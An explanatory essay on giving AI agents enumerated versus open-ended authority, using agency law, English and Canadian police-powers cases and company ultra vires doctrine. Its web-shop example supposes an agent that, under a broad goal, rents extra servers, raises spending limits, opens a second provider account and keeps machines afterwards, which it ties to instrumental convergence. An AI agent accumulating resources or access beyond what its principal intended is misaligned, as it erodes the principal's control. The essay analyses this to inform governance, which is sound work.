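# Enumerated and Open-Ended Grants of Authority for AI Agents

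## Two ways to give an agent authority

An AI agent is a software system that acts on someone's behalf. It might send messages, buy goods, edit files or run other programs, choosing each step partly from the result of the last. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) defines it as an artificial entity that changes the state of its environment in accordance with an objective function, a rule that scores how well things are going. Whoever deploys an agent has to decide what it may do, either by stating a goal and leaving the means to the agent or by listing the actions it may take and allowing no others. Lawmakers and judges have long experience with both forms, in police powers, company charters and the powers of public bodies.

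### Principals, agents and grants

Most of the vocabulary comes from the law of agency. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of American common law, agency arises when one person (the principal) agrees that another (the agent) will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The agent has actual authority to do something if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the agent to do it. The agent has a duty to stay within that authority, and the principal can ordinarily withdraw the authority by telling the agent.

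An AI agent is not an agent in this full legal sense, because software doesn't consent to anything and a court can't fine it. But one party still decides what another may do and bears the consequences. "Principal" here always means the person or body that gives the authority. Computer security uses the word in the opposite sense. The glossary in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defines a principal as the entity that receives authorizations.

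A grant of authority is the act or text by which a principal sets what an agent may do. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) calls this a mandate and defines it as a revocable record of the agent's goals, scope, duration, risk tolerance and constraints. A grant can be very short. Even a thermostat's temperature setting can count as a minimal, partial mandate by that definition, because it specifies a condition to maintain and the owner can change it at will.

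Agents also pursue things that nobody explicitly asked for. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a chapter of teaching materials on American law, gives the example of a principal who tells an agent to drive a package across the country. The agent may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf because the delivery requires it. Fuel is an instrumental goal in this example, meaning something an agent pursues because it helps achieve something else. For an AI agent, the equivalents of fuel are mostly money, computing power, access and influence. Gaining them as a means to another goal is called resource acquisition.

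### What happens when the text doesn't mention an act

An enumerated grant lists the kinds of action an agent may take and forbids all others. An open-ended grant states a goal or duty and permits any action that serves it, including actions the grant doesn't mention, unless a prohibition rules them out.

Let A be the set of actions the agent can take, and P the subset of A that it is permitted to take. Let u be the objective, a function that scores each action by how well it serves the goal in the present situation. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, defines authorization in much the same way, with a vocabulary of actions, a permitted subset, and a rule that denies every consequential action outside the subset.

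For an enumerated grant, the principal writes a list L, and the permitted set is whatever on that list the agent is able to do:

P = A ∩ L

For an open-ended grant, the principal supplies u and perhaps a set F of forbidden actions. The permitted set is then every available action that does better than waiting, minus the forbidden ones:

P = {a in A : u(a) > u(wait)} \ F

Anyone who has the list and knows the agent's abilities can work out the enumerated P in advance. The open-ended P changes with the situation, and someone, usually the agent, has to judge whether each step serves the goal.

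The law is more precise than the formula for the open-ended grant. Under the Restatement, which Open Casebook quotes, an agent may take acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. An instruction to repair a car's brakes plainly covers choosing which socket to use. The casebook's example at the other extreme is opening a research laboratory for new braking technology, which the instruction would not reasonably cover even though the laboratory could conceivably lead to better brakes. A principal who gives an AI agent a broad goal relies on the agent to judge which acts that goal reasonably covers.

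In a starker example from *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves the agent to decide which platform to use, what transactions to enter, which customers to target and how to market to them.

Access control is the branch of computer security concerned with who may use what. Imperial College London's *Default Authorisation* calls its two defaults "default negative" (everything is forbidden unless someone has explicitly authorised it) and "default positive" (everything is allowed unless someone has explicitly forbidden it). An enumerated grant is default negative. An open-ended grant is close to default positive but somewhat narrower, because the act must also serve the goal.

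The defaults matter most when whoever writes the grant forgets something. Portland State University's *Access Control and Authorization* explains that a list of allowed items fails closed, while a list of denied items fails open as soon as an entry is left out. If an enumerated grant omits a useful operation, the agent gets stuck and people soon notice. If an open-ended grant omits a prohibition, the agent may take the harmful action, and perhaps nobody will notice for a while.

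Many real grants mix the two forms. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats autonomy as one dimension of any delegated task, ranging from requests that let the agent decide how to pursue sub-tasks to requests that are far more specific and prescriptive. Distinguishing the pure forms is still useful because most of the arguments for and against each depend on the default.

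### A web service and its agent

One example will serve throughout. A company runs a web shop on a group of rented servers, and uses an AI agent to keep it running. Under the open-ended grant, the company tells the agent to "keep the service up at reasonable cost". Under the enumerated grant, the company gives it five operations:

- read the logs
- restart a server
- roll back a release (return to the previous version of the software)
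- add up to two servers
- page an engineer

On most days the choice of grant makes no visible difference. Suppose a server runs out of memory overnight and stops answering. The agent reads the logs, finds the stuck process and restarts the server. Restarting is on the list of permitted actions and is also the cheapest way to keep the service up, so an agent under either grant would do it. A company that watched its agent for a quiet month might therefore see little sign that the wording of the grant matters.

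A bare list can allow acts that a stated goal would rule out, so the enumerated set isn't always contained in the open-ended one. For example, the list allows the agent to restart a healthy server at the busiest hour of the day. The open-ended grant doesn't, because the restart does nothing for the service.

### Powers, purposes, prohibitions and abilities

People who talk about "limiting" an agent tend to conflate four things: the list of powers L (which acts it may do), the statement of purpose u (for what end), the list of prohibitions F (which acts are excluded) and the agent's ability A (what it can in fact do). Each can change while the other three stay the same, as the web service example shows.

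An agent's ability can change while its instructions stay the same. Suppose an administrator replaces the agent's login with one that can also close customer accounts. The five operations and the goal are unchanged, but the agent can now do much more damage. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel making a similar point about people, that the purpose for which someone may use a delegated power is narrower than the purposes for which they are able to use it. A thermostat's grant consists only of a goal, but this worries nobody because the thermostat can only switch the heating on and off. Much of the safety of older automation probably came from a small A rather than from the wording of its instructions.

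The purpose can also change while the powers stay the same. The company could keep all five operations but tell the agent to minimise spending on servers. The agent would then use those operations quite differently, for instance by never adding a server. A list of powers doesn't specify which of them to use, or when, so an agent with an enumerated grant still needs something like u to choose among the permitted acts.

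The company might add clearing temporary files to the list as a sixth operation. This would change only what the agent is permitted to do, since its login already allowed it to clear those files and its goal is the same as before.

Prohibitions are the easiest to confuse with a list of powers, since both look like restrictions. Suppose the company adds the rule "never write to customers". Under the enumerated grant this changes nothing, because none of the five operations involves writing to customers. Under the open-ended grant it removes an option, such as asking shoppers to come back in an hour when the load has dropped. Chief Justice Roberts drew the same distinction for governments in the opinion reprinted in Open Casebook's *NFIB v. Sebelius (2012)*, a case about American health insurance law. The US Constitution lists the powers of the federal government and separately prohibits some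 acts, for example in the Bill of Rights. The prohibitions matter only where the government has authority to act. If no listed power supports a law, Congress may not pass it, even if the law breaks no prohibition. The individual states, by contrast, need no constitutional authorization to act where no prohibition applies.

A company that tells its agent to "look after the shop and stay out of the billing system" has stated a purpose and a prohibition but has not listed any powers. The agent is still allowed to do anything outside the billing system that helps the shop, though the company may think it has given the agent a narrow job.

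### Limiting tasks and limiting resources

A list can limit an agent's tasks or its resources. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes task scoping, which specifies the actions or workflows an agent may perform, from resource scoping, which specifies the information, tools and other resources it may use or modify. The list of five operations is an example of task scoping. A resource-scoped version would give the agent access to the shop's servers and logs, but not to the billing system or the customer database.

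Limits on an agent's actions and limits on its resources overlap, but neither fully replaces the other. An agent that may only restart servers doesn't need the customer database, and an agent without access to that database can't email the customers in it. An agent with full access to the servers, however, could delete files, install software or switch off the monitoring without going beyond the resources it was given. Similarly, an agent allowed to restart servers, with no limit on which ones, could restart the payroll system.

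South and colleagues favour resources as the foundation. Resources are usually discrete, so people can count and group them, and ordinary software can enforce the limits without interpreting anything. Tasks are harder to define, especially open-ended ones. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) go further and call it infeasible to enumerate every operation an agent might need. They would instead limit access to resources, reusing the access rules an organisation already has. That seems right for a general office assistant, but less obviously so for the web service, where five operations cover most of an ordinary week's work.

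A good entry on a list combines both kinds of limit. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that each permission name the resource, the allowed operation, any bounds on values, an expiry date, whether the agent may pass the permission on, and what approval it requires. By that standard, "add up to two servers" is rather loose. It specifies an operation and a numerical bound, but the agent could pick the most expensive machines and keep them for a year. A tighter entry would be "add up to two servers of the standard size to the shop's own group, for at most 24 hours, with no right to delegate." The limit of two is still ambiguous, since an agent that adds two servers every night stays within it only on a generous reading. Courts face a related problem when a listed power seems unusable without an unlisted one.

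### Where the two grants part ways

Now suppose a popular news site links to the shop one evening and traffic rises tenfold. The shop would need about eight more servers to keep its pages loading.

With the enumerated grant, the agent adds two servers and pages an engineer. Until the engineer wakes up and rents the other six, the shop is slow and some customers give up.

With the open-ended grant, the agent can rent all eight at once. An hour of failed orders may well cost more than the servers do, so the expense looks reasonable. The agent might also ask the hosting provider for a higher spending limit, open an account with a second provider in case the first runs short, or keep the extra machines after the rush in case there is another one. Each step arguably serves the goal, and each leaves the agent with more computing power, money or access than before. None of them requires a malfunction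 or bad intent. The agent is doing what the company asked, and its only limit is the phrase "at reasonable cost".

This is a small instance of a larger worry. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that agents with very different final goals, which they pursue for their own sake, would find many of the same instrumental goals useful. This thesis is known as instrumental convergence. For example, many agents would try to acquire resources, because having more of them makes almost any goal easier to reach.

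The example raises two questions. The first is whether a list of powers reduces resource acquisition, and if so, whether it makes the agent less inclined to acquire resources or only less able to. The agent with five operations stopped at two servers, but eight would still have served its goal better. The second is what the principal loses by using a list. The shop lost orders that evening because nobody had foreseen a tenfold rise in traffic, and Riedl and Desai think such gaps are unavoidable. They write that for a complex agent in a complex environment, it is impractical, if not impossible, to enumerate all acceptable behaviours or all constraints. A principal who lists prohibitions instead of powers therefore runs into the same difficulty.

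## Police powers: general duties and listed powers

Police officers in England and Canada have both enumerated and open-ended grants of authority. Statutes list many of their powers and attach conditions to each. The common law, the body of rules that judges have built up case by case, also gives every constable a few very broad duties. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Dedman* (1985), these duties are to preserve the peace, prevent crime, and protect life and property.

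A police duty such as preventing crime does not carry the power to do whatever prevents crime, even though it looks much like the goal in an open-ended grant. Courts allow officers plenty of latitude when they interfere with nobody, as when they watch a street corner. But an officer who stops, searches or arrests someone needs legal authority for that act, from either a statute or the common law, a rule the Supreme Court of Canada restated in *Fleming v. Ontario* (2019). The same court wrote in *R. v. Mann (P.H.)* (2004) that "police powers and police duties are not necessarily correlative". Still, some common-law powers do come from the duties, and judges have to decide which.

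In American law, "police power" is a state's general power to legislate for the health, safety and welfare of its people. It covers vaccination rules and building codes as well as policing, and it belongs to the legislature rather than to police officers. Because states have this general power, they don't need a list of subjects they may legislate on, as Congress does.

### The car in Waterfield

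The usual test for a constable's common-law powers comes from *R v Waterfield*, a 1963 English case. Jochelson sets out the facts in *Ancillary Issues with Oakes*. A car had crashed into a wall, and the police suspected dangerous driving. Eli Waterfield owned the car, but his friend Geoffrey Lynn had apparently been driving it, and the police couldn't arrest anyone until they knew more. Two constables later found Lynn in the parked car and wanted to search it. Waterfield arrived, told them they couldn't impound it, and told Lynn to drive away. The constables blocked the car, but Lynn drove forward and one constable had to move out of the way.

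Both men faced charges of assaulting a constable in the execution of his duty. That charge only works if the constable was doing his duty at the time, so the Court of Criminal Appeal had to decide whether blocking the car counted. It began by asking what the constables were actually doing, and whether this was on its face an unlawful interference with someone's liberty or property. Stopping a man from driving off plainly was. The court then asked two questions:

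1. Did the conduct fall within the general scope of a duty that statute or common law imposes on the police?
2. If it did, was it nevertheless an unjustifiable use of the powers that go with that duty?

Investigating a suspected crime is clearly part of a constable's job, so the difficult question was whether the constables were justified in detaining the car. Nobody had charged or arrested either man. The court held that the constables were therefore not acting in the execution of their duty, and it quashed the assault conviction.

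The police lost the case that Canadian courts later relied on to create a series of new police powers. Justice Binnie of the Supreme Court of Canada called the case "an odd godfather" for those powers.

### How the test became a source of new powers

At first, Canadian judges used the test much as the English court had. In *Knowlton* (1974), police had cordoned off the area around a hotel during a visit by the Soviet premier. A man who wanted photographs tried to push past two constables, and they arrested him. The Supreme Court held that he had obstructed officers in the execution of their duty.

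In *Dedman*, by contrast, the Ontario police were stopping drivers at random to look for drunk ones. Dedman pulled over when signalled, the officer smelled alcohol, and Dedman then failed to give an adequate breath sample. No statute authorised the random stop. The Ontario Court of Appeal thought this didn't matter because he had complied, but the Supreme Court of Canada held that obeying an unlawful direction doesn't make it lawful.

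However, the court held by four votes to three that the common law supplied the missing authority. The majority reasoned that the general duties of the police include controlling traffic, and that police may lawfully interfere with liberty if doing so is necessary to carry out a duty and reasonable given the liberty affected and the public purpose served. It considered the stops lawful because drunk driving was a serious problem, driving is a licensed activity, the stops were short, and the police had publicised the programme.

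Nobody had accused Dedman of assaulting or obstructing an officer. The court was now using the test to decide whether a police power existed at all. Canadian judges call this use of the test the ancillary powers doctrine. An ancillary power is a kind of incidental power, which is an unlisted power that courts imply because a listed power or duty requires it.

Chief Justice Dickson dissented. He thought the majority had stepped onto "a slippery slope" by authorising an otherwise unlawful interference solely because it was reasonably necessary for general police duties.

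More than a decade later, the court applied the doctrine again, to quite different situations. In *Godoy* (1999), someone rang the emergency number from a flat and the line went dead. A man at the door told the police there was no problem and tried to shut it. They forced their way in and found his injured partner. The court held that police may enter a home after such a call to find the caller, learn the reason for the call and give help, but not to search the home more generally.

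*Mann* concerned a man who matched the description of a burglary suspect and was walking near the scene. The Supreme Court of Canada held that officers may briefly detain a person if they have reasonable grounds to suspect a connection with a particular crime. They may also pat the person down for weapons if they have reasonable grounds to believe that someone's safety is at risk. The officer had felt something soft in Mann's pocket, reached in and found marijuana. The court held that reaching into the pocket went too far, and it restored Mann's acquittal. In *Clayton* (2007), the court upheld a roadblock that police had set up within minutes of a report of men with handguns.

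In 2008, the Supreme Court of Canada decided two cases about dogs trained to smell drugs. *R. v. Kang-Brown (G.)* concerned a traveller at the Calgary bus terminal whose bag contained cocaine, and *A.M.* concerned backpacks in a school gymnasium. Jochelson's *Crossing the Rubicon* explains the unusual split in the votes. Six of the nine judges found the searches unreasonable, so both accused won. But a different majority of five held that police have a common-law power to use the dogs without a warrant if they have suspicion. Four of those five required reasonable suspicion, and the fifth would have accepted a more generalised kind. The other four judges refused to create the power and thought any gap in the law was a matter for Parliament.

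In *Mann* and the dog cases, the individual went free but the police gained a new power. Jochelson found that these three cases were the only exceptions to a run of results in the state's favour since Canada adopted its constitutional bill of rights, the Charter, in 1982. Skolnik and MacDonnell (2021), in *Policing Arbitrariness*, point out that once a court has recognised a power, any officer may use it when the conditions hold, even if the officer in the original case got it wrong. They also think each recognised power makes the next one look less extreme. For example, the court later allowed police to take a genital swab from an arrested man without a warrant, partly by comparing the swab with the strip searches it had already allowed.

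### The refusal in Fleming

In May 2009 Randolph Fleming was walking through Caledonia, Ontario, with a Canadian flag, on his way to a rally against the occupation of disputed land by members of the Six Nations, an Indigenous nation. When police vehicles came towards him, he stepped onto the occupied land to avoid them. Eight to ten protesters began moving in his direction. An officer arrested him to stop others from attacking him, not because he had done anything unlawful. He spent time in a cell and later sued.

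The Supreme Court of Canada found that preventing violence is plainly part of the police duty to keep the peace. But it held unanimously that preventing violence by other people does not require a police power to arrest someone who is acting lawfully.

The judges applied an especially strict standard for three reasons. The power would be used against people who were not suspected of anything. It was preventive, so officers would act on a prediction. And because such arrests rarely lead to charges, courts would seldom review them. The police also did not need the power, because they could use less drastic measures, and the Criminal Code already let them arrest anyone who resisted those measures for obstruction. The judges therefore treated the existing statutory powers as a reason not to add an unlisted one.

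The Court of Appeal majority had relied on the arrest's effectiveness, since no breach of the peace followed. The Supreme Court replied that there had been no real risk of violence, and that effectiveness would not have justified the arrest anyway. It called the view that effectiveness is enough "a recipe for a police state".

The doctrine is therefore a good deal narrower than a pure open-ended grant. Let u(a) again stand for how well an action serves the duty, and let c(a) measure how far it intrudes on someone's liberty. Besides u(a) > u(wait), the ancillary powers doctrine requires that no gentler action would do about as well:

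there is no b in A with u(b) ≈ u(a) and c(b) < c(a)

Even then, c(a) must be proportionate to the importance of the duty. Fleming's arrest was unlawful because the officers had gentler options. The trial judge thought they could have formed a buffer between him and the protesters or called for more officers.

A company could hold an AI agent with a broad goal to a similar standard. In the web shop's evening rush, renting all eight extra servers might meet the standard, because nothing smaller would keep the pages loading. Opening an account with a second hosting provider as a precaution probably wouldn't, since the agent could ask an engineer first. But the agent would have to apply the standard itself, in the moment, and the Ontario officers got it wrong when they had to make the same kind of judgment.

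### The list in the 1984 Act

Jochelson notes that British courts, unlike Canadian ones, haven't used the Waterfield test to create police powers. In England and Wales, new powers have come mainly from Parliament, and the central statute is the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984.

Section 1 of the Act lets a constable stop and search a person or vehicle in a public place for stolen goods, offensive weapons, burglary tools and a few other kinds of article. The constable must have reasonable grounds to suspect that the search will find such an article. Before starting, the constable must take reasonable steps to give their name and police station and to tell the person what the search is for and why. The constable can't require the person to remove any clothing in public other than an outer coat, jacket or gloves. Another section requires a written record of the search, with some exceptions.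 These conditions serve the same purpose as the limits that the Canadian court placed on the pat-down in *Mann*, but Parliament published them before any search took place.

The arrest power in section 24 has a similar structure. In its present form, which dates from 2006, it lets a constable arrest without a warrant anyone they reasonably suspect of an offence. The constable must also have reasonable grounds to believe that the arrest is necessary for one of several listed reasons, such as finding out the person's name, preventing injury or allowing a prompt investigation. The officer still has to judge what is necessary, but only to decide whether to use a known power for a known reason, which is a much smaller question than whether the power exists.

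Section 17 lists the purposes for which a constable may enter premises without a warrant, including arresting someone for an indictable offence (broadly, a more serious one), recapturing an escaped prisoner, and saving life or limb. It then abolishes all the common-law rules that had allowed constables to enter without a warrant, except the power to enter to deal with or prevent a breach of the peace.

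The section doesn't say why Parliament kept this power, but the rest of the list suggests a plausible reason. Most of its entries require somebody to arrest or recapture. A breach of the peace isn't in itself a criminal offence in England, and the old power exists so that police can act before anyone has committed one. Suppose neighbours report shouting and threats in a house, and the police arrive before anybody has been hit. There may be no indictable offence yet, and the danger may fall short of a threat to life or limb. To cover such cases with a list, Parliament would have had to describe in advance the many ways a quarrel can turn violent, so it was easier to keep a power defined by its purpose.

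The purpose is also fairly narrow. English and Canadian courts agree that violence is the core of a breach of the peace, and that merely annoying or unruly behaviour doesn't qualify. The surviving power is therefore much less open-ended than a general power to enter houses to prevent crime would be.

Officers can still misuse the power. In *McLeod v United Kingdom* (1998), police entered a woman's house while her former husband was collecting furniture from it. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the power was clear enough to count as law, but found that the officers had violated her right to respect for her home because she was out and there was little or no risk of disorder.

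The Supreme Court of Canada has gone further towards relying on listed powers, at least for arrests. In *Fleming*, it doubted whether police still needed a common-law power even to arrest people who are themselves about to breach the peace, since the Criminal Code already authorizes nearly all such arrests.

### Malone and the missing prohibition

In another English case, *Malone v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1979), the judge, Sir Robert Megarry, took a far more permissive view of what the state may do. James Malone, an antiques dealer, learned while on trial for handling stolen goods that the police had arranged for the Post Office to tap his telephone. The Home Secretary had signed a warrant, but no statute gave him the power to authorise tapping. Malone sued, and Megarry ruled against him.

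Megarry reasoned that in England everything is permitted unless the law expressly forbids it, and he applied this to the state as well as to private citizens. No law forbade the tapping. It wasn't a trespass, because the Post Office did it on its own lines without entering Malone's premises, and English law recognised no general right to privacy. But he added that the subject badly needed legislation.

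This is compatible with the rule that police need authority to interfere with liberty or property, because the tapping didn't interfere with anything that English law protected at the time. The result shows how much an open-ended grant depends on somebody having written the right prohibitions, and nobody had written one against telephone tapping.

Malone took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which in 1984 found a violation of his right to respect for private life. The court held that English law didn't indicate with reasonable clarity how far the authorities' discretion extended or how they were to use it. Parliament responded with the Interception of Communications Act 1985, which made unauthorised interception a crime and allowed warrants only for listed purposes, such as national security and serious crime. *Malone* is therefore a poor guide to public authority today. English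 law also starts from the opposite rule for bodies created by statute, which need positive authority for what they do.

### Whether anyone can know the power in advance

Fleming couldn't have looked up whether the police were allowed to arrest him. The trial judge thought that the police had a power to arrest people to prevent a breach of the peace, but that the danger wasn't serious enough to justify using it. A majority of the Court of Appeal thought the arrest was lawful. In October 2019, more than ten years after the event, the Supreme Court held that the police had no such power.

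The core of the rule-of-law objection to the ancillary powers doctrine is that people should be able to find out what officials may do to them before the officials do it. Jochelson argues that a conscientious citizen can't have fair notice of a power that no court has yet declared. He also objects that under the doctrine, judges both create a power and rule on whether it is constitutional. Normally, Parliament passes a law and judges then decide whether it violates the Charter.

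Skolnik and MacDonnell report a related argument by James Stribopoulos, another Canadian legal scholar, that courts exist to protect rights and that creating police powers at the expense of liberty is inconsistent with that role. Courts may also be bad at creating them, because a judge mostly has to work with what the parties bring, while a legislature can gather evidence and consult the people affected. In principle the legislature can correct a power that turns out badly, but Skolnik and MacDonnell say that it rarely does, and Stribopoulos thinks the doctrine itself gives lawmakers less reason to act.

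The main reply is that powers made case by case fit the situation better. Coughlan (2007), in *Common Law Police Powers and the Rule of Law*, describes a trade-off between predictability and a more tailored response, and thinks reasonable people can settle at various points between the two. In *Godoy*, the police had no statute to rely on and an injured woman was in the next room, so the court could fit the new power to that kind of emergency. People also have notice of the power after the decision, since the court tries to attach clear conditions to each power it recognises. Over time, these decisions add something like a list to the broad duties, but courts add each power only after someone has already suffered from its absence from the list.

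The reply seems persuasive for rare emergencies but much less so for routine practices. The roadside checks in *Dedman* were a planned and publicised programme, so there was time to ask the legislature first. Ontario later passed a statute on the subject, and in 1990 a majority of the Supreme Court upheld random vehicle stops under it. According to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *R. v. Ladouceur*, officers could stop people only for reasons related to driving and could ask only about driving offences. The statute made the power easier to know about but not especially narrow, since officers still didn't need to suspect the driver of anything.

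Coughlan was more worried about judges using the doctrine routinely. He thought the Supreme Court was beginning to decide whether a power had existed by asking only whether it approved of what an officer had decided on the spot. He called this "rule by people, not by law". *Fleming* partly addresses this concern, because the court defined the claimed power before it looked at the arrest and rejected it for every case of that kind. Its answer therefore didn't depend on how sensibly the officers had behaved.

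## Company charters and acts beyond a company's powers

Company law moved from listed purposes to open-ended authority, while legislatures have tended to add lists of powers to the broad duties of the police. A Victorian company had to register a list of its purposes, and a contract outside the list was void. A company formed in England today can carry on any lawful business unless its constitution restricts it.

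### Who wrote the list and whom it protected

A charter creates a corporation and defines what it may do. In early modern England, charters usually came from the Crown, often for some public purpose and with a monopoly attached. Getzler's *Corporate Torts in England* explains that after the *Case of Sutton's Hospital* (1612), a chartered corporation had roughly the legal capacity of a human being. Acts beyond its charter were still valid, though the Crown could go to court to have the charter revoked. Corporations created by Parliament, however, had only the powers that their statute gave them, expressly or by implication.

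*The Joint Stock Companies Act, 1856* made it much easier to create a company. Seven or more people could form one for any lawful purpose other than banking or insurance by signing and registering a memorandum of association. The memorandum had to state the company's purposes in an objects clause. The founders now wrote this list themselves, instead of Parliament writing it for each company.

The clause protected investors and the people who dealt with the company. Someone who bought shares in a carriage factory wasn't supposed to end up owning part of a foreign railway, and a lender could see roughly what the company might do with the money. In a 1918 case, Lord Parker pointed out that a narrow clause reduces the investors' risk, while a wide one is safer for anyone signing a contract with the company. A contract is less likely to fall outside a wide clause.

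An act outside the objects was ultra vires, which is Latin for "beyond the powers". A contract of this kind was void, meaning that in law it had never existed. Neither side could enforce it, however honestly they had made it. (A voidable contract, by contrast, is good until someone with the right to do so sets it aside.)

### The Belgian railway

The leading case is *Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Co v Riche* (1875). The company's memorandum listed what it could do: make, sell and hire out railway carriages and other railway equipment, carry on business as "mechanical engineers and general contractors", and deal in mines, land, timber, coal and metals. The directors bought a concession to build a railway from Antwerp to Tournai, in Belgium, and hired a contractor named Riche to build it. The company later backed out. When Riche sued, the company argued that it had never had the power to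 make the contract.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, read "general contractors" as referring only to the sort of contracts that mechanical engineers make, because otherwise the clause would have allowed every kind of business. The company therefore had no power to build a railway, although it could make things for railways.

The judges in the court below had divided equally over what followed from this because they disagreed about the default. Mr Justice Blackburn thought that a corporation could make any contract unless Parliament had taken that ability away, and he found no sign that the Companies Act 1862 had done so. He conceded that if the question were whether Parliament had *given* the company the ability to contract outside its objects, the answer would also be no. The Act's silence could therefore support either result, depending on which question the court asked.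 The House of Lords asked whether Parliament had given the power, and ruled against Riche.

Riche also argued that the shareholders had ratified the contract, that is, approved it afterwards. A principal can often do this when an agent has exceeded its authority. Lord Cairns explained why the shareholders could not do so here by comparing the company's two founding documents, in a passage that *Secretarial practice*, an old handbook for company secretaries, reprints. The memorandum is the company's charter and limits what the company itself can do. The articles of association are its internal rules and settle, among other things, what the directors may do on its behalf. If directors break the articles but stay within the memorandum, the shareholders can approve the act, because the company could have done it itself. If the act goes beyond the memorandum, nobody in the company can approve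 it. Cairns said that even the shareholders' unanimous consent would have made no difference.

The shareholders' approval was not enough, even though their money was at stake, because, as Getzler explains, people who bought shares later had also relied on the memorandum, and perhaps creditors had too. The 1862 Act also gave companies no way to change their objects, and ratification would have let them do so indirectly.

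### How drafters removed the limit

The House of Lords softened the rule in *Attorney-General v Great Eastern Railway* (1880), which allowed companies to do things reasonably incidental to their objects. But few founders wanted to rely on a judge's idea of what was incidental, so their lawyers wrote longer lists of objects.

*Cotman v Brougham* (1918) is an extreme example. Despite its name, Essequibo Rubber and Tobacco Estates had a memorandum that covered a huge range of activities, including dealing in shares. It underwrote an issue of shares in the Anglo-Cuban Oil, Bitumen and Asphalt Company, promising to take any that the public didn't buy. Both companies later failed, and Essequibo's liquidator argued that a rubber company had no power to underwrite the shares.

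Judges had often dealt with long lists by identifying a company's main object and treating everything else as a means to it. Essequibo's lawyers had anticipated this and ended the clause by stating that each item should be treated as a separate object, not as subordinate to any other. The House of Lords applied those words and held that the company had the power. It also noted that the registrar had already accepted the memorandum, which by statute settled whether the registration was valid. Lord Wrenbury agreed with the result but complained that such clauses confused powers with purposes and buried a company's real business under a mass of words.

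Drafters then made the directors' opinion part of the list. The objects of Bell Houses, a property developer, included any other business that, in the directors' opinion, the company could advantageously carry on in connection with its existing business. It introduced another firm, City Wall Properties, to a source of finance and asked for a fee of £20,000. City Wall refused to pay, arguing that arranging finance was beyond Bell Houses' powers. In *Bell Houses v City Wall Properties* (1966), the Court of Appeal held that the directors' honest belief was enough to bring the transaction within the clause.

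In the notation used earlier, the list L now included, roughly, "any action a for which the directors believe that u(a) > u(wait)". An enumerated grant with such an entry is effectively open-ended. Actions still had to be connected to the company's existing business, which limited the grant a little, but the directors decided what counted as connected.

The lists grew because founders could add an object with a line of print, but could lose a contract if they left one out. Banks and suppliers also preferred wide clauses. Future shareholders had the most to gain from a short list, but they weren't present when the lawyers drafted it. A list tends to grow when the party it binds also writes it, unless somebody else can refuse an entry. The registrar could in theory have refused entries, but in practice he accepted the long clauses.

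Even a long list of objects didn't always cover what a company did. Introductions Ltd began by providing services to foreign visitors around the time of the 1951 Festival of Britain, and ended up breeding pigs. A bank lent it money, knowing the money was for pig breeding. The company's memorandum included a power to borrow and declared every item an independent object. In *Re Introductions* (1970), the Court of Appeal still held that the bank couldn't enforce the loan, because borrowing isn't an end in itself and pig breeding wasn't among the objects. The court in effect treated borrowing as an instrumental goal, legitimate only if it served a listed purpose.

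### Lacking a power and misusing one

In *Rolled Steel Products v British Steel Corporation* (reported in 1986), the Court of Appeal separated two questions that *Re Introductions* had blurred. Mr Shenkman, a director of Rolled Steel, had an interest in another company that owed money to British Steel, and he had personally guaranteed part of that debt. Rolled Steel then gave its own guarantee and security for the other company's debts, which brought Rolled Steel no benefit. Shenkman took part in the board's decision without properly declaring his interest, so the board's approval was invalid.

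Rolled Steel's memorandum allowed it to give guarantees. The trial judge still called the transaction ultra vires, because its purpose was improper and British Steel knew of the irregularity. The Court of Appeal disagreed about the reason, holding that the company had the power to give guarantees whatever the motive, and that the directors had misused that power.

A contract that a company has no power to make is void even if the other party didn't know that, whereas a contract made by directors misusing a power stands unless the other party knew or should have known about the misuse. British Steel knew, so it lost even though the company had the power to make the contract. All the shareholders together can ratify a misuse of power, but not an act that the company had no capacity to do.

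The web shop's agent could exceed its powers by renting a ninth server when its list allows two. It could also misuse a power it has by restarting a healthy server at the busiest hour. Checking the list reveals only the first problem. To detect the second, someone has to ask what the restart was for.

### The Companies Act 2006

By the time of *Rolled Steel*, Parliament had already begun to dismantle the doctrine. An official committee had recommended in 1945 that companies should have the powers of an individual in their dealings with outsiders, but little changed until Britain joined the European Economic Community. Getzler describes how European law required member states to protect people who traded with companies across the common market. Britain made a first change in 1972 and went further in 1989. The amended Companies Act 1985 (*Part I Formation and Registration of Companies; Juridical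 Status and Membership*, 2005) let shareholders ratify an act beyond the company's capacity by special resolution, which needs a three-quarters majority. This reversed Lord Cairns's firm position in *Ashbury* that shareholders could not ratify such an act.

Section 31 of the *Companies Act 2006* then reversed the default, making a company's objects unrestricted unless its articles specifically restrict them. According to the Act's official notes, the objects do not affect what a company can do unless it chooses to limit them. In *Remember the memorandum avoiding pitfalls with objects* (2017), however, the law firm Reed Smith warned that uncertainty remained for companies formed before October 2009, whose old clauses could still restrict them.

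Sections 39 and 40 of the *Companies Act 2006* protect outsiders even if a company restricts its objects. Nobody can challenge a company's act on the ground that its constitution gave it no capacity. If an outsider deals with the company in good faith, the law treats the directors' power to bind it as unlimited. The outsider needn't check the constitution, and knowing that the directors are exceeding their powers isn't by itself bad faith. Directors and people connected to them get less protection, because the company can set aside an unauthorised deal with one of them.

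A shareholder can still ask a court to stop an unauthorised act before it happens, which is the nearest thing in the Act to blocking. But the shareholder has to hear about the plan and go to court before the company is legally obliged to carry it out.

The limits still apply inside the company. Section 171 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires directors to follow the company's constitution and to use each power only for the purposes for which it was granted. A director who breaks either rule may have to compensate the company.

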